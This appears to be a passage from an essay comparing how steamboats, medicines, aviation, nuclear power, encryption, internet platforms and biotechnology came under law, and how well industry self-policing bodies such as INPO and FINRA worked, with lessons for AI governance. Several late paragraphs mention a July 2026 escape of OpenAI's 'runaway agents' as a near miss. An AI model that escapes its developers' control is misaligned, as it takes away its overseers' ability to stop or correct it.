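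Congress had relied on harsh penalties to make up for weak inspection. A crew member whose negligence killed someone faced up to ten years of hard labour, but juries would not convict people of manslaughter for ordinary carelessness. Mashaw reports only 18 federal prosecutions in the first decade. Nine led to convictions, and the government cancelled or reduced the penalties in six of those. Congress also made engineering mistakes. It required owners to control their rudders with iron rods or chains instead of rope, but this made the boats so hard to steer that Congress dropped the rule in 1843.

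Edmund Burke, the Commissioner of Patents, reviewed the act in 1848 and recommended a private alternative, heavier civil liability backed by the safety conditions that insurers imposed on steamboats. But insurers had stopped covering losses from boiler explosions by 1842. Insurers might not discipline AI developers either, because they can respond to a danger they don't understand by refusing to cover it.

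In 1852 Congress tried again, this time paying inspectors a salary and sending the inspection fees to the Treasury. The inspectors tested boilers at one and a half times their working pressure and licensed engineers and pilots. Congress also barred officials from issuing papers to a passenger steamer until it complied with the act, so for the first time a public body could keep an unsafe boat off the river. Because inspectors had to know steamboats, many came from the industry, and the act disqualified them from cases in which they had an interest.

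Owners in the east tended to oppose the new law, while those in the west wanted the government to take over the cost of inspection. Owners supported licensing engineers. Langlois and colleagues suggest that licensing may have solved a prisoner's dilemma, since no owner could then save money by hiring an unqualified engineer.

Officially reported deaths on the western rivers fell from 1,571 in the five years before the act to 315 in the five years after it. Mashaw warns that the earlier figure came from newspapers, which exaggerated. In the late 1850s, newspapers still counted nearly twice as many deaths as the inspectors did.

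Langlois and colleagues use a better measure, the number of explosions per million miles travelled by passengers and crew. They found that the rate had already halved between the late 1820s and the five years before the 1838 act, which had no measurable effect. In 1853, the first full year under the new law, the rate was less than a quarter of what would be expected from the earlier trend. By 1860 it was 58 percent of the expected rate. The new law seems to have brought forward improvements that boilermakers would have made anyway, perhaps a decade later.

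Steamboat owners lost the freedom to govern themselves while their boats were getting safer. Traffic was growing so fast that people kept reading about disasters, and few readers considered the death rate per mile travelled. AI developers could likewise improve their safety record per user and still face a law after one bad accident.

Medicines took longer to come under law. Americans had been buying patent medicines (branded remedies, often with secret ingredients) since colonial times, but the economic historian Marc Law dates the first federal drug law to 1848, and it covered only imports. The first general law came in 1906, after a series of magazine articles on dangerous remedies and *The Jungle*, Upton Sinclair's novel about the meat industry.

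The 1906 act banned adulterated and misbranded drugs. It also made the standards in two reference books, the United States Pharmacopoeia and the National Formulary, binding for the drugs they listed. Private professional bodies continued to write both books. Companies could still sell a new drug without telling the government, and officials had to prove that a label was false before they could remove the product. The Supreme Court later ruled that the act did not cover claims about a drug's effects. Congress responded in 1912 by banning false claims of this kind, but only where the seller intended to deceive.

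*Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years* (Meadows, 2006) describes how little this achieved. A former shirt salesman sold an extract of horsetail weed as a treatment for diabetes. The government took him to court and produced the death certificates of diabetics who had taken it, but the jury found for the salesman.

A bill to replace the act reached the Senate in 1933 and stalled for five years. Then a Tennessee company dissolved a drug in a chemical relative of antifreeze and sold it as Elixir Sulfanilamide, killing 107 people, many of them children. A 1938 law then required companies to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before they sold it, but if the agency didn't respond in time, the drug was approved automatically. Congress didn't require the FDA's explicit consent, or evidence that the drug worked, until 1962. A near miss was enough to prompt that change. Thalidomide, a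 sedative, had caused birth defects in thousands of European babies, but Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had kept it off the American market.

The rule that nobody may sell a new drug without official permission came 56 years after the first general US drug law. Drug companies still run the trials, and the FDA judges their evidence.

In 1838, 1938 and 1962, politicians were already working on the problem when the disaster came. The Senate had passed its steamboat bill, the drug bill was five years old, and Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry. Steamboat explosions in 1824 and 1830, when less groundwork existed, led to a failed bill and a research grant. A disaster can also make a law stricter than its sponsors intended. According to Law, no bill before the Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths had required approval before sale.

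### When companies ask for the law

In 1914 a scheduled airline began carrying paying passengers across Tampa Bay in Florida. Twelve years later President Calvin Coolidge signed the Air Commerce Act. The Federal Aviation Administration's history *The First Federal Regulator for Aviation* (2012) recounts that many people feared chaos as unregulated aircraft and uncertified pilots filled the skies, and that commercial interests pushed the government to set safety standards. According to the FAA, industry leaders believed the airplane could not reach its full commercial potential without those standards.

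The act instructed the Secretary of Commerce to license pilots, certify aircraft as airworthy, investigate accidents and run the airways. It left airports to others, and private companies continued to design, build and fly the aircraft. RealClearHistory's *FAA Chronological History, From 1926-96* (2020) records that Western Air Express began one of the first regular American passenger services three days after Coolidge signed the act. Aviation therefore came under law when regular passenger service was just beginning, whereas steamboats had already carried passengers for a generation before they were regulated.

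President Coolidge had little enthusiasm for regulation or flying, but he signed the Air Commerce Act. Downs, in *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926*, calls the act a triumph of Coolidge's philosophy of government and notes that he was the last president never to have flown. His example suggests that a president who generally leaves business alone may still sign a safety law when the affected industry wants one. The AI industry has so far failed to persuade President Trump to do so, but it is less united than the aviation industry was.

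Wildeford also used aviation as the example of voluntary practices that later became law. The industry's 1926 request for regulation fits that pattern only partly. Careful airlines could train their own pilots, but they wanted the government to ground reckless competitors whose crashes frightened away everyone's passengers, because they couldn't do it themselves.

In 1901 contaminated antitoxin killed 13 children in St Louis, and the next year Congress required makers of vaccines and antitoxins to hold a federal licence. EBSCO's *Pure Food and Drug Act and Meat Inspection Act* notes that manufacturers lobbied for this law to restore public confidence and get rid of unfair competition. Wood (2012), in *The Strategic Use of Public Policy*, found that many food and drug manufacturers also worked to get the 1906 Pure Food and Drug Act passed.

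Marc Law explains why honest companies might want regulation. Some products are "credence goods", whose quality buyers can't judge even after using them. For example, a patient who recovers doesn't know whether the medicine helped. Customers therefore can't punish bad sellers, so a seller of good medicine gains when the government exposes them.

But companies can also use safety law against rivals whose products are good. Local butchers supported meat inspection because it hurt the large Midwestern packers, and one school of historians thinks national food companies wanted the 1906 act to burden smaller firms. Law and Gary Libecap found a mixture of motives behind the act, and found that the magazine exposés determined when it passed. Law warns against treating producers' support as proof of capture. The same caution applies to David Sacks's charge against Amodei, because Anthropic's request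 for a law doesn't show whether the law would be good. That depends on what the law requires and who can afford to comply.

### Technologies under government control from the start

Nuclear energy never had a period of commercial self-regulation. The US government built the first bombs, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a new civilian commission a monopoly over fissionable material and the plants that produced it. The act also restricted nuclear information from the moment anyone created it, a rule known as "born secret". Loke treats that rule as the legal successor to the voluntary secrecy that Szilard and other physicists had organised before the war effort took over.

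Later laws loosened the monopoly. By 1954 the government wanted private companies to develop nuclear power, and companies wanted access to the technology, so a new Atomic Energy Act let them own reactors under licence. The first full-scale American nuclear power station began supplying electricity in 1957, eleven years after the first statute. The same year, Congress limited the companies' liability for accidents, which private insurers would not cover in full.

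The Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote nuclear power and keep it safe. Critics thought it favoured the industry, and in 1974 Congress abolished it and gave reactor licensing to a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Utilities own and run most American reactors today and have reviewed one another's plants since 1979, but they cannot start a reactor without the regulator's permission.

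Cryptography, the design of codes that keep messages secret, also began largely as government work. American arms-export law already covered cipher equipment when companies began selling encryption for computers in the 1970s. A company could sell strong encryption freely at home but needed a licence to export it. Many companies sold one weak version everywhere to avoid maintaining two.

The government also tried voluntary restraint. In 1981 a study group that included academics and the National Security Agency recommended that researchers voluntarily submit papers on cryptography to the agency before publication. Some did, but the scheme never controlled cryptography research. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed Clipper, an encryption chip whose keys officials could obtain with legal authority. Technology companies and civil liberties groups fought the plan, and few people bought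 the chip.

By then foreign companies were selling strong encryption, and anyone could copy the software over the internet. Online shops needed encryption to protect credit card numbers. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish his encryption program, sued the government on free speech grounds, and a federal appeals panel sided with him in 1999. In January 2000 the administration let companies export most retail encryption products after a single technical review. The government had mostly given up trying to keep strong encryption from foreigners, though some controls remain.

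The histories of nuclear power and cryptography are the reverse of what the usual argument describes. In both, the government started with strong control and then handed part of it to private companies. It kept the right to forbid a reactor but lost most of its practical control over cryptography, because a reactor is expensive and hard to hide, while a program can be copied for free.

### Two decades of private leadership online

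American policy openly favoured self-regulation for the early commercial internet. In 1996 Congress passed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects websites from most liability for what their users post and for good-faith decisions to remove it. The next year the Clinton administration made "the private sector should lead" the first principle of its *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*. Congress passed narrower laws on copyright and children's privacy in 1998, but the platforms wrote their own rules about speech, advertising and recommendation and decided how to enforce them.

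This ended gradually rather than after a single disaster. Over the next twenty years people came to distrust the platforms for many reasons, including terrorist recruitment, foreign interference in elections, the consultancy Cambridge Analytica's misuse of Facebook data, and the suicide of Molly Russell, a British schoolgirl who had seen large amounts of material about self-harm. Whistleblowers and leaked documents added to the suspicion that companies knew more about these harms than they admitted.

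European governments tried voluntary schemes for social media before they turned to law. In 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed with the European Commission to review most reports of illegal hate speech within 24 hours. Germany made its own removal deadlines binding in 2017. The EU's Digital Services Act followed in 2022, with fines of up to 6 percent of worldwide revenue, and Britain's Online Safety Act in 2023, with fines of up to 10 percent.

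The platforms still write most of their own rules under these laws. The European act requires the largest ones to assess the risks they create and to pay for a yearly independent audit. This is uncomfortably similar to the arrangement of 1838, when steamboat owners paid their inspectors, although the European act sets conditions for auditors' independence and gives the Commission power to investigate.

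The United States has passed no comparable law. Its platforms are the clearest case on this list of large companies that stayed mostly unregulated at home despite years of public anger. One reason is that the First Amendment protects much of what a regulator would want to control. Another is that the anger is divided, which can keep it from producing a law. Some politicians accuse the platforms of removing too much content, and others of removing too little.

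### The exception in biology

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining genetic material from different sources. When the technique appeared in the early 1970s, some biologists worried that it might produce a dangerous microbe. In 1974 Paul Berg and other leading researchers publicly asked colleagues to suspend certain experiments. They met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 and agreed that research could resume, with stricter precautions for experiments likely to be more dangerous.

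According to Loke, a large part of the motive was to avoid regulation by outsiders. The effort worked well. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines based on the Asilomar recommendations and made them a condition of its grants. Congress considered several bills in 1977 and 1978 but passed none, and there is still no federal statute devoted to recombinant DNA research. The NIH relaxed its rules as experience showed that most of the work was safer than people had feared.

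This is the best evidence against the thesis, but the scientists governed themselves under unusual conditions. Most needed NIH money, so a laboratory that broke the rules could lose its funding. Loke adds that the field was small, and that journals and prominent scientists supported the moratorium. Even so, James Watson, who shared a Nobel Prize for the structure of DNA, voted against the recommendations.

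The funding rule did not cover private companies, though most said they would follow the guidelines. Their products were still subject to existing law. Before Genentech and Eli Lilly brought human insulin made with the technique to market in 1982, they had to get approval under the drug laws of 1938 and 1962. In 1986 the Reagan administration confirmed that existing agencies would regulate biotechnology under existing statutes. The EU instead passed two directives specifically on biotechnology in 1990.

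The biologists kept control over the details of research, under a public funder's supervision. Earlier disasters with other drugs had already led to laws on drug sales, so the biologists did not keep control over those.

### How long private rule lasted

The dates below are American unless the entry names another place.

| Technology | First commercial use | First binding national statute | What triggered it | Who asked for it | What stayed in private hands |
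|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat boilers | 1807 | 1838, with a much stronger act in 1852 | Fatal explosions, including the *Moselle* | Presidents Jackson and Van Buren, engineers; some owners by 1852 | Design, ownership and operation |
| Medicines | Colonial era | 1848 for imports, 1906 generally; approval rules in 1938 and 1962 | Press exposés, then Elixir Sulfanilamide and thalidomide | Reformers, federal officials and some manufacturers | Drug development and trials; the two reference books |
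| Aviation | 1914 | 1926 | Fear of crashes and a stunted market | The aviation industry | Airlines and manufacturing; later, some certification work |
| Nuclear energy | 1957 | 1946; private reactors from 1954, separate regulator from 1974 | The atomic bomb | Government and scientists; companies in 1954 | Nothing at first, later ownership and operation |
| Recombinant DNA | 1982 | No dedicated statute; NIH grant conditions from 1976, EU directives in 1990 | Scientists' warnings about new microbes | The scientists themselves, for guidelines | Much of the detail of safe laboratory practice |
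| Cryptography | 1970s, for computers | Arms-export laws, already in force; relaxed in 2000 | Military secrecy | Security agencies | Domestic sale and use, later most exports |
| Internet platforms | 1990s | No general US statute; Germany 2017, EU 2022, Britain 2023 | Two decades of scandals | Campaigners, bereaved parents and European governments | Most content rules and product design |

The time between a technology's commercial start and its first statute varied widely. Security law already covered nuclear energy and exported encryption before there was a commercial market. The first statute took 12 years for aviation, a little over 20 for European platforms, 31 for steamboats and more than a century for medicines. Effective law took longer in some cases. Steamboats had no law that worked until year 45, and drugs did not need full approval until 1962, 56 years after the 1906 statute.

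AI came under its first broad law unusually fast. The EU enacted its AI Act 19 months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Counting from the commercial language models of 2020, the wait was about four years, still shorter than for any other technology on the list that private companies brought to market with no controls already in place. But the steamboat and drug laws suggest that a statute's date is a poor guide to when anyone will be able to stop a dangerous product.

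### Did the outcome decide the choice of cases?

Selection bias is a serious objection to arguing from these examples. People who want to show that technologies end up under law naturally think of technologies that did. Government agencies also write some of the history, so technologies without an agency are less likely to be covered. Meadows's article appeared in the FDA's own magazine for the agency's centenary, and the FAA published two of the accounts of the 1926 act.

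The usual lists of earlier technologies leave out ordinary software, which companies have sold since the 1960s and which now runs banks, hospitals and power grids. The United States regulates software in particular uses, such as medical devices and aircraft, but has no general law requiring it to be safe. The EU passed a broad law on the security of digital products only in 2024. Spreadsheets and shipping containers also changed the world economy without getting their own safety regulator.

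These omissions weaken one version of the thesis, because they suggest that large economic effects aren't enough to bring a technology under dedicated law. The cases that ended in strict control involved sudden deaths or military power. A prediction about AI should therefore depend more on its dangers to life and security than on its share of the economy.

Whether strict regulation looks like the normal result also depends on which technologies are compared with AI. *Lessons from the Past for Regulating AI* (2024), an essay from George Washington University, uses commercial flight, biotechnology and the internet. Of these, only commercial flight soon got a dedicated federal safety regulator.

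Of the seven technologies in the table, steamboats, medicines, aircraft and nuclear power acquired safety statutes and regulators in the United States, while recombinant DNA research, domestic encryption and internet platforms did not. Four out of seven is only weak support for the word "rarely", especially since the list leans towards famous examples of regulation. Adding European law raises the count to six, which may be the more useful figure for companies that sell worldwide.

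Loke's search had the opposite bias, since it looked for cases in which private actors had restrained themselves. Only six of its 20 leads resembled AI closely enough and had enough information available. Even in these cases, governments usually stepped in afterwards, which is fairly strong support for the thesis because Loke wasn't looking for regulation. But they didn't always impose stricter rules. After makers of synthetic DNA agreed on standards for screening their orders, the US health department published guidance that was weaker than either of the industry's standards.

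A better study would list technologies that people thought momentous or dangerous when they first appeared and trace what happened to all of them, including those now forgotten. Without such a study, the historical record supports only the modest claim that private companies seldom keep sole control of a technology that visibly kills people or matters to the military. They can take decades to lose that control, and they often keep most of the technical work afterward.

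### Where AI fits

The people who built early steamboats didn't fully understand them. Mashaw describes engineers with only a sketchy idea of how their engines worked, and experts who blamed explosions on careless operation until the *New Haven* exploded in 1830 without any sign of it. AI developers are in a similar position with models whose behaviour they can test but not fully explain. The steamboat case suggests that governments can regulate a technology that is poorly understood, but that the lack of understanding makes the first laws bad. Public research helped, but slowly, because few copies of the Franklin Institute's findings were printed and many people on the rivers never saw them. Burke's report of 1849, which reprinted long extracts from the findings, had a print run of 10,000.

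AI also resembles medicine because customers can't easily judge whether it is safe. That gives careful developers a reason to want public certification, as the vaccine makers did in 1902. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, they can spread across borders as encryption software did, so export controls may fail as they did in the 1990s. A model that stays on a company's own computers is easier to control.

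Recombinant DNA is a weaker precedent for AI self-governance than it first appears. Frontier AI developers are few, as the biologists were, and some of them have asked for restraint. But their money comes from private investors, so no public funder can withdraw it if they break an agreement. And while biologists relaxed their rules as the accidents they feared failed to happen, AI developers got more reason to worry in 2026, first from Mythos and then from OpenAI's runaway agents.

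Of the seven cases, nuclear energy is the closest to frontier AI in military importance, but it began as a government monopoly. Private companies built frontier AI, and officials are now trying to gain control of technology the government doesn't own. None of the cases clearly shows how that turns out.

The July 2026 escape of OpenAI's agents was arguably a near miss like thalidomide, and Congress has not passed a law in response. That tells us little about whether it eventually will, since it regulated steamboats only after the *Moselle* exploded, years after the *Aetna* and the *Helen McGregor*. Legislators now have texts to work from that they lacked during the first AI scares, including the bill that Ted Cruz blocked in September. If a serious accident comes, they could act within months and, judging by the drug law of 1938, might pass something stricter than any bill now before them.

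## Where has self-regulation lasted, and why?

Private rules can last for decades. American nuclear utilities have inspected one another's plants since the early 1980s, stockbrokers have disciplined one another through an industry body since 1939, and video-game publishers have paid for their own ratings board since 1994. But federal regulators have overseen nuclear power and stockbroking the whole time, and other industries that tried something similar did much worse.

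### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Little radiation escaped, but public support for nuclear power fell sharply. A presidential commission called for stricter regulation and also told the industry to set and police its own standards. That December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

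In *Hostages of Each Other*, the standard history of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the political scientist Joseph Rees (1994) calls INPO's success surprising and attributes it to the utilities' dependence on one another. Before the Three Mile Island accident, each utility had mostly kept to itself. Afterwards, the utilities understood that a second accident at any plant could destroy the whole industry.

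INPO writes standards that go beyond federal rules and sends teams to check whether plants meet them. In 2011, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill studied INPO as a possible model for offshore drilling. It reported that a team of about 20 people spent two weeks at a plant. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. INPO matched industry salaries, so it avoided the government's usual trouble hiring experts.

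INPO now spends less time on strong plants and more on weak ones. According to INPO's own chapter in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, each plant still gets either a full peer review or a smaller visit about every two years. INPO has a budget of about $110 million, mostly from members' dues, and expected to borrow 650 people from the industry for short assignments in 2025.

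INPO grades each plant from 1 (best) to 5. The oil spill commission reported that INPO's president read out every plant's grade once a year to the utilities' chief executives in a private room. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain why on the spot. A 5 meant problems serious enough to shut the plant, and no plant had received one since the late 1980s.

Bad grades also cost money. The utilities jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers damage to their plants and charges less for well-graded ones. A utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had found equally good oversight elsewhere, and none had ever tried. Federal rules require reactor owners to carry property insurance, so a utility that lost its cover would struggle to run a reactor.

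INPO has no legal power to close a plant, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does. From December 1984 INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where employees were sleeping on the job. INPO wrote letters, held meetings and sent more inspectors, but the owner still did too little. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. The owner then submitted a recovery plan, which an INPO panel condemned. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) recounts that INPO also took the unusual step of giving its unheeded warnings to the company's board and the NRC. Several of the company's top executives lost their jobs.

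The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) made its reputation at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant, but its pressure there failed for more than two years and worked only after the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had closed the plant. INPO now has a standing policy of making sure the NRC learns of any breach of federal rules that a utility fails to report.

American plants have become much more reliable since 1979, and their workers receive far less radiation. It is hard to say how much of this is due to INPO, because every operator joined, leaving no non-members to compare, and the NRC tightened its own rules after the same accident. INPO also wrote some of the most detailed accounts of its own work. It has missed problems too. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole almost through the lid of the reactor vessel.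 INPO and the NRC had visited the plant for years without catching the damage.

The public can't see INPO's grades. INPO argues that staff will speak frankly only if their words stay private, which is plausible, but utilities also want secrecy to protect their reputations. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes a lawsuit by the owner of Three Mile Island against the reactor's manufacturer. When damaging evidence about both companies began to come out, other plant owners pressed them to settle. Companies that share a reputation have reason to prevent accidents but also to hide embarrassing facts, so outsiders need a regulator who can see the evidence.

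INPO is now having trouble getting newcomers to join. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers by April. Many of these companies come from Silicon Valley and have never built a reactor. An adviser to one of them, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit before the company knew how the NRC would oversee small commercial reactors. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, warned in *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026) that a serious event at any plant, including a newcomer's, would hurt the entire industry.

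The NRC meanwhile plans to inspect power plants less often, which its chair justifies partly by the strength of the industry's safety culture. INPO earned that confidence through its work with the old utilities. If the newcomers don't join INPO, some of them could get lighter inspection from the NRC and no inspection from INPO.

### Stockbrokers and the SEC

Congress began regulating stock exchanges in 1934, but many brokers traded outside them. The Maloney Act of 1938 let those brokers form associations to discipline their own members under the SEC's supervision. William O. Douglas, then the SEC's chairman, compared the government's role to a loaded shotgun kept behind the door. Brokers formed the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), which registered with the SEC in 1939.

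Brokers didn't have to join the NASD, but its members could deny outsiders the discounts that dealers gave one another. A broker who stayed out paid the same prices as the public, which made it hard to earn a living. In 1983 Congress made membership compulsory for nearly all brokers who traded outside the exchanges. In 2007 the NASD merged with the part of the New York Stock Exchange that policed its member firms, and the combined body became FINRA.

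The SEC gained more control over these rules over time. Since 1975 it has had to approve most changes in advance, and it can rewrite a rule itself. In the present process, as Thomas describes it, a minor change takes effect as soon as FINRA publishes it, and the SEC has 60 days to reverse it. A bigger revision goes out for public comment first and often takes a few months. The SEC also requires a majority of FINRA's directors to come from outside the industry.

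That requirement came partly from a scandal. In 1994 two economists noticed that dealers on the Nasdaq market rarely quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices artificially wide. The NASD, which owned Nasdaq and was supposed to police the dealers, hadn't stopped it. The SEC censured the NASD in 1996, and the NASD agreed to spend another $100 million on enforcement. FINRA and the SEC later both failed to catch Bernard Madoff, a former chairman of Nasdaq, before his fraud collapsed in 2008. The arrangement has lasted almost ninety years without being especially effective. It survived partly because the SEC could force it to change after each failure.

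From 2004 the SEC ran a much looser, voluntary programme in which the largest investment banks assessed their own risks. The oil spill commission cites it as a warning. Bear Stearns and others badly misjudged their investments in mortgages, and in 2008 the SEC's chairman ended the programme, calling it "fundamentally flawed". The banks could leave the programme and did much of the checking themselves, whereas FINRA employs its own examiners and its members can't keep trading if they leave.

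### Chemical companies without inspectors

In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The chemical industry responded with Responsible Care, a program that the American trade association made a condition of membership in 1988. Members promised to follow codes on pollution, plant safety and other matters. They reported on their own progress, and the association didn't require outside audits until the mid-2000s. It could expel a member that broke the codes, but it relied on peer pressure instead.

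Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They followed about 3,600 plants at 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic releases that plants must report to the government. They weighted each chemical by how harmful it was and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. Companies that were dirtier than their peers were more likely to join. After joining, members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox thought the programme's lack of penalties had attracted companies that wanted its good name but didn't intend to do much for it.

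In two 2013 papers, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger studied the years 1988 to 2001, adjusting statistically for the fact that companies chose whether to join. In the pollution paper, they found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted releases by about 16 percent compared with similar plants outside the programme. This was a large effect, since releases from all the plants were falling by about 4 percent a year. But in the accident paper, they found that membership cut accidents by 69 percent, or about three a year for every 100 plants.

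These results can both be right. An explosion wrecks a company's plant, kills its workers and gets the whole industry into the news, so each company gains directly from learning how others avoid one. Routine pollution mostly harms the neighbours, and the harm can't be traced to a particular day. Alternatively, members may simply have reported their releases more honestly, which would make them look dirtier than they were. If the first explanation is correct and also applies to AI, developers will learn from one another about runaway agents much faster than they deal with slower harms, such as people becoming dependent on chatbots.

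Power companies are an even closer comparison. While building up INPO, they resisted federal rules on coal ash, the toxic waste from coal-fired power stations. They offered a voluntary plan, and the Environmental Protection Agency held back from regulating. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee collapsed and released more than a billion gallons of ash. The dam's owner, the Tennessee Valley Authority, also runs nuclear plants and belongs to INPO. Its coal managers faced much less outside inspection and much looser regulation than its nuclear managers did.

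The offshore oil industry had plenty of expertise, but the group that wrote its safety standards, the American Petroleum Institute, was also its main lobbyist. The government often adopted those standards as law. Industry officials told the oil spill commission that the standards had fallen to a level almost every company could already meet. From 2004 to 2009, the death rate per hour worked was more than four times higher in American waters than in European ones, although many of the same companies worked in both.

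The commission wanted the oil industry to create its own version of INPO and keep it separate from the industry's lobbyists. In 2011 the industry set up a Center for Offshore Safety inside the American Petroleum Institute, which lobbies for oil companies. INPO keeps its safety work separate from lobbying by staying out of public and political campaigns for nuclear power.

### Video games and the power of shops

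Video game ratings are a low-stakes case of self-regulation that works. After Senate hearings in 1993 on violent games such as *Mortal Kombat*, two senators introduced a bill to set up a federal ratings commission. The industry created the Entertainment Software Rating Board the next year, and the bill did not pass.

Video game publishers send the Entertainment Software Rating Board a description and footage of each game, and the board's raters assign an age category. No law requires a rating, but console makers won't license an unrated game and most large shops won't stock one. The board can also fine publishers that hide content. After people found a hidden sex scene in *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas* in 2005, the board changed the game's rating to adults only, and big retailers took it off their shelves.

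Shops were slow to enforce the ratings. When the Federal Trade Commission sent unaccompanied teenagers to buy games rated for people aged 17 and over, 85 percent succeeded in 2000, but only 13 percent did in 2010. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent games to minors, which removed most of the threat of regulation, yet the ratings have continued.

The ratings therefore seem to be an exception to the rule that private schemes need a regulator ready to step in. Console makers and shops could block the sale of a product, and they had little to gain from allowing it. The board could also correct a mistake easily by changing the label.

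The cloud companies that supply AI developers with computing power could also act as gatekeepers. But Google, Microsoft and Amazon develop their own models and have invested in other developers, so they would lose money by turning a model away. Changing a model's label also does nothing about serious harm the model has already caused.

### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

The FAA can't employ enough engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's own employees to approve designs on its behalf. In 2011, when this shared oversight looked like a success, the oil spill commission described it as a good example of industry and government sharing experts.

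Boeing used this system to certify the 737 MAX. The aircraft had new software, called MCAS, that relied on a single sensor at a time and could push the nose down without the pilot's command. Boeing made the software much more powerful during development, and key FAA officials didn't know the full extent of the change. Pilots' manuals left MCAS out. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings triggered the software on two flights. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

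In 2020, after an investigation, a House of Representatives committee published a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39 percent of the employees who acted for the FAA said they had felt undue pressure. These employees had a public duty to find problems, but their employer wanted the aircraft certified quickly. INPO's visiting inspectors also have a conflict of interest, since they come from the industry, but they never inspect their own employer, and it's in their interest to know if another company's plant is unsafe.

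The FAA had far more legal power than INPO has ever had. It could have refused to certify the aircraft, but its staff didn't understand the software well enough to see why they should. Congress responded in December 2020 by giving the FAA more say in choosing the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf and by banning interference with them. Congress kept delegation, and probably had to, because the expertise was still at Boeing. AI regulators will have the same problem. They can borrow a developer's staff to explain a model, but they also need their own experts who can tell when the explanation is wrong.

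### Which conditions do AI developers meet?

Researchers who study these precedents for AI tend to be hopeful. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, draw on aviation and nuclear power to conclude that voluntary, industry-led initiatives can be useful in AI because they can use developers' expertise and money to deal with new risks. Five of their recommendations are for industry consortia and two for national regulators, so they don't expect the industry to manage alone. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) found similar optimism among researchers who apply nuclear safety regulation to AI.

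Some of this optimism comes from the choice of cases. Simpson and colleagues picked two industries with strong regulators, where consortia had already helped improve safety. Responsible Care and coal ash would have given less reason for optimism.

One of the consortia they advise is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Thomas wrote in April that every major frontier developer except Elon Musk's company belonged to it. The forum is AI's closest equivalent to INPO. The table compares AI developers with the other industries on four conditions that recurred in the successful cases.

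| Industry | Does one company's failure hurt the others? | Who inspects? | Heaviest private penalty | Regulator in reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear operators | Yes, badly | INPO staff and other utilities' employees | Suspension from INPO, and possible loss of insurance | The NRC, which can close a plant |
| Stockbrokers | Somewhat | FINRA's examiners | A permanent ban | The SEC, which can rewrite the rules |
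| Chemical makers, to 2001 | Yes, after an accident | Each company inspected itself | Expulsion from the trade association | Environmental and safety agencies, for legal limits only |
| Video-game publishers | Somewhat | The ratings board | No rating, so few shops or consoles | Very little since 2011 |
| Boeing's 737 MAX | Somewhat | Boeing employees acting for the FAA | None | The FAA, which lacked key information |
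| AI developers, 2026 | Partly | Developers, outside testers they invite and federal testers | None | Some powers, but no federal licensing agency |

AI developers partly meet the condition of a shared reputation. Trout expects an AI version of Three Mile Island to damage every developer, and Amodei's reaction to the escape of OpenAI's agents fits this. But utilities in 1979 mostly had regional monopolies, so they lost nothing by helping a neighbour, and frightened customers couldn't switch to a utility with safer reactors. AI customers can switch in minutes, so a developer known for caution might even gain from a rival's accident if the accident was small.

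Even developers that cared only about the public would need some way to check one another. Trout points out that if several well-meaning companies each judge separately whether a model is safe, the most optimistic company will release first, and it is also the most likely to be wrong. The problem gets worse as the number of companies grows.

AI developers don't regularly inspect each other. They came closest in the summer of 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's released models and published the results. The Frontier Model Forum helps its members share information, which it distinguishes from incident reporting and incident response. None of this amounts to sending a team into a competitor's offices for two weeks. Trout thinks the Forum has "a very long way to go" before it resembles INPO.

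Trade secrets are the main obstacle to AI developers inspecting each other. An engineer on loan from OpenAI would learn a great deal at Anthropic that had nothing to do with safety. INPO has the same problem with reactor start-ups, and is negotiating confidentiality agreements before it can talk to some of them. Permanent examiners like FINRA's would probably suit AI better than engineers borrowed from rivals, if someone paid them well enough. They would also need an agreed standard to inspect against. INPO took years to develop one for a few types of reactor, and AI models change faster than that.

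Developers have no real private sanctions to fear either. The Forum can't make anyone join, and it has no legal authority over the companies that do. Rost found no body to which developers must justify their safety decisions, whereas a utility's chief executive who gets a bad grade must justify theirs in front of every competitor.

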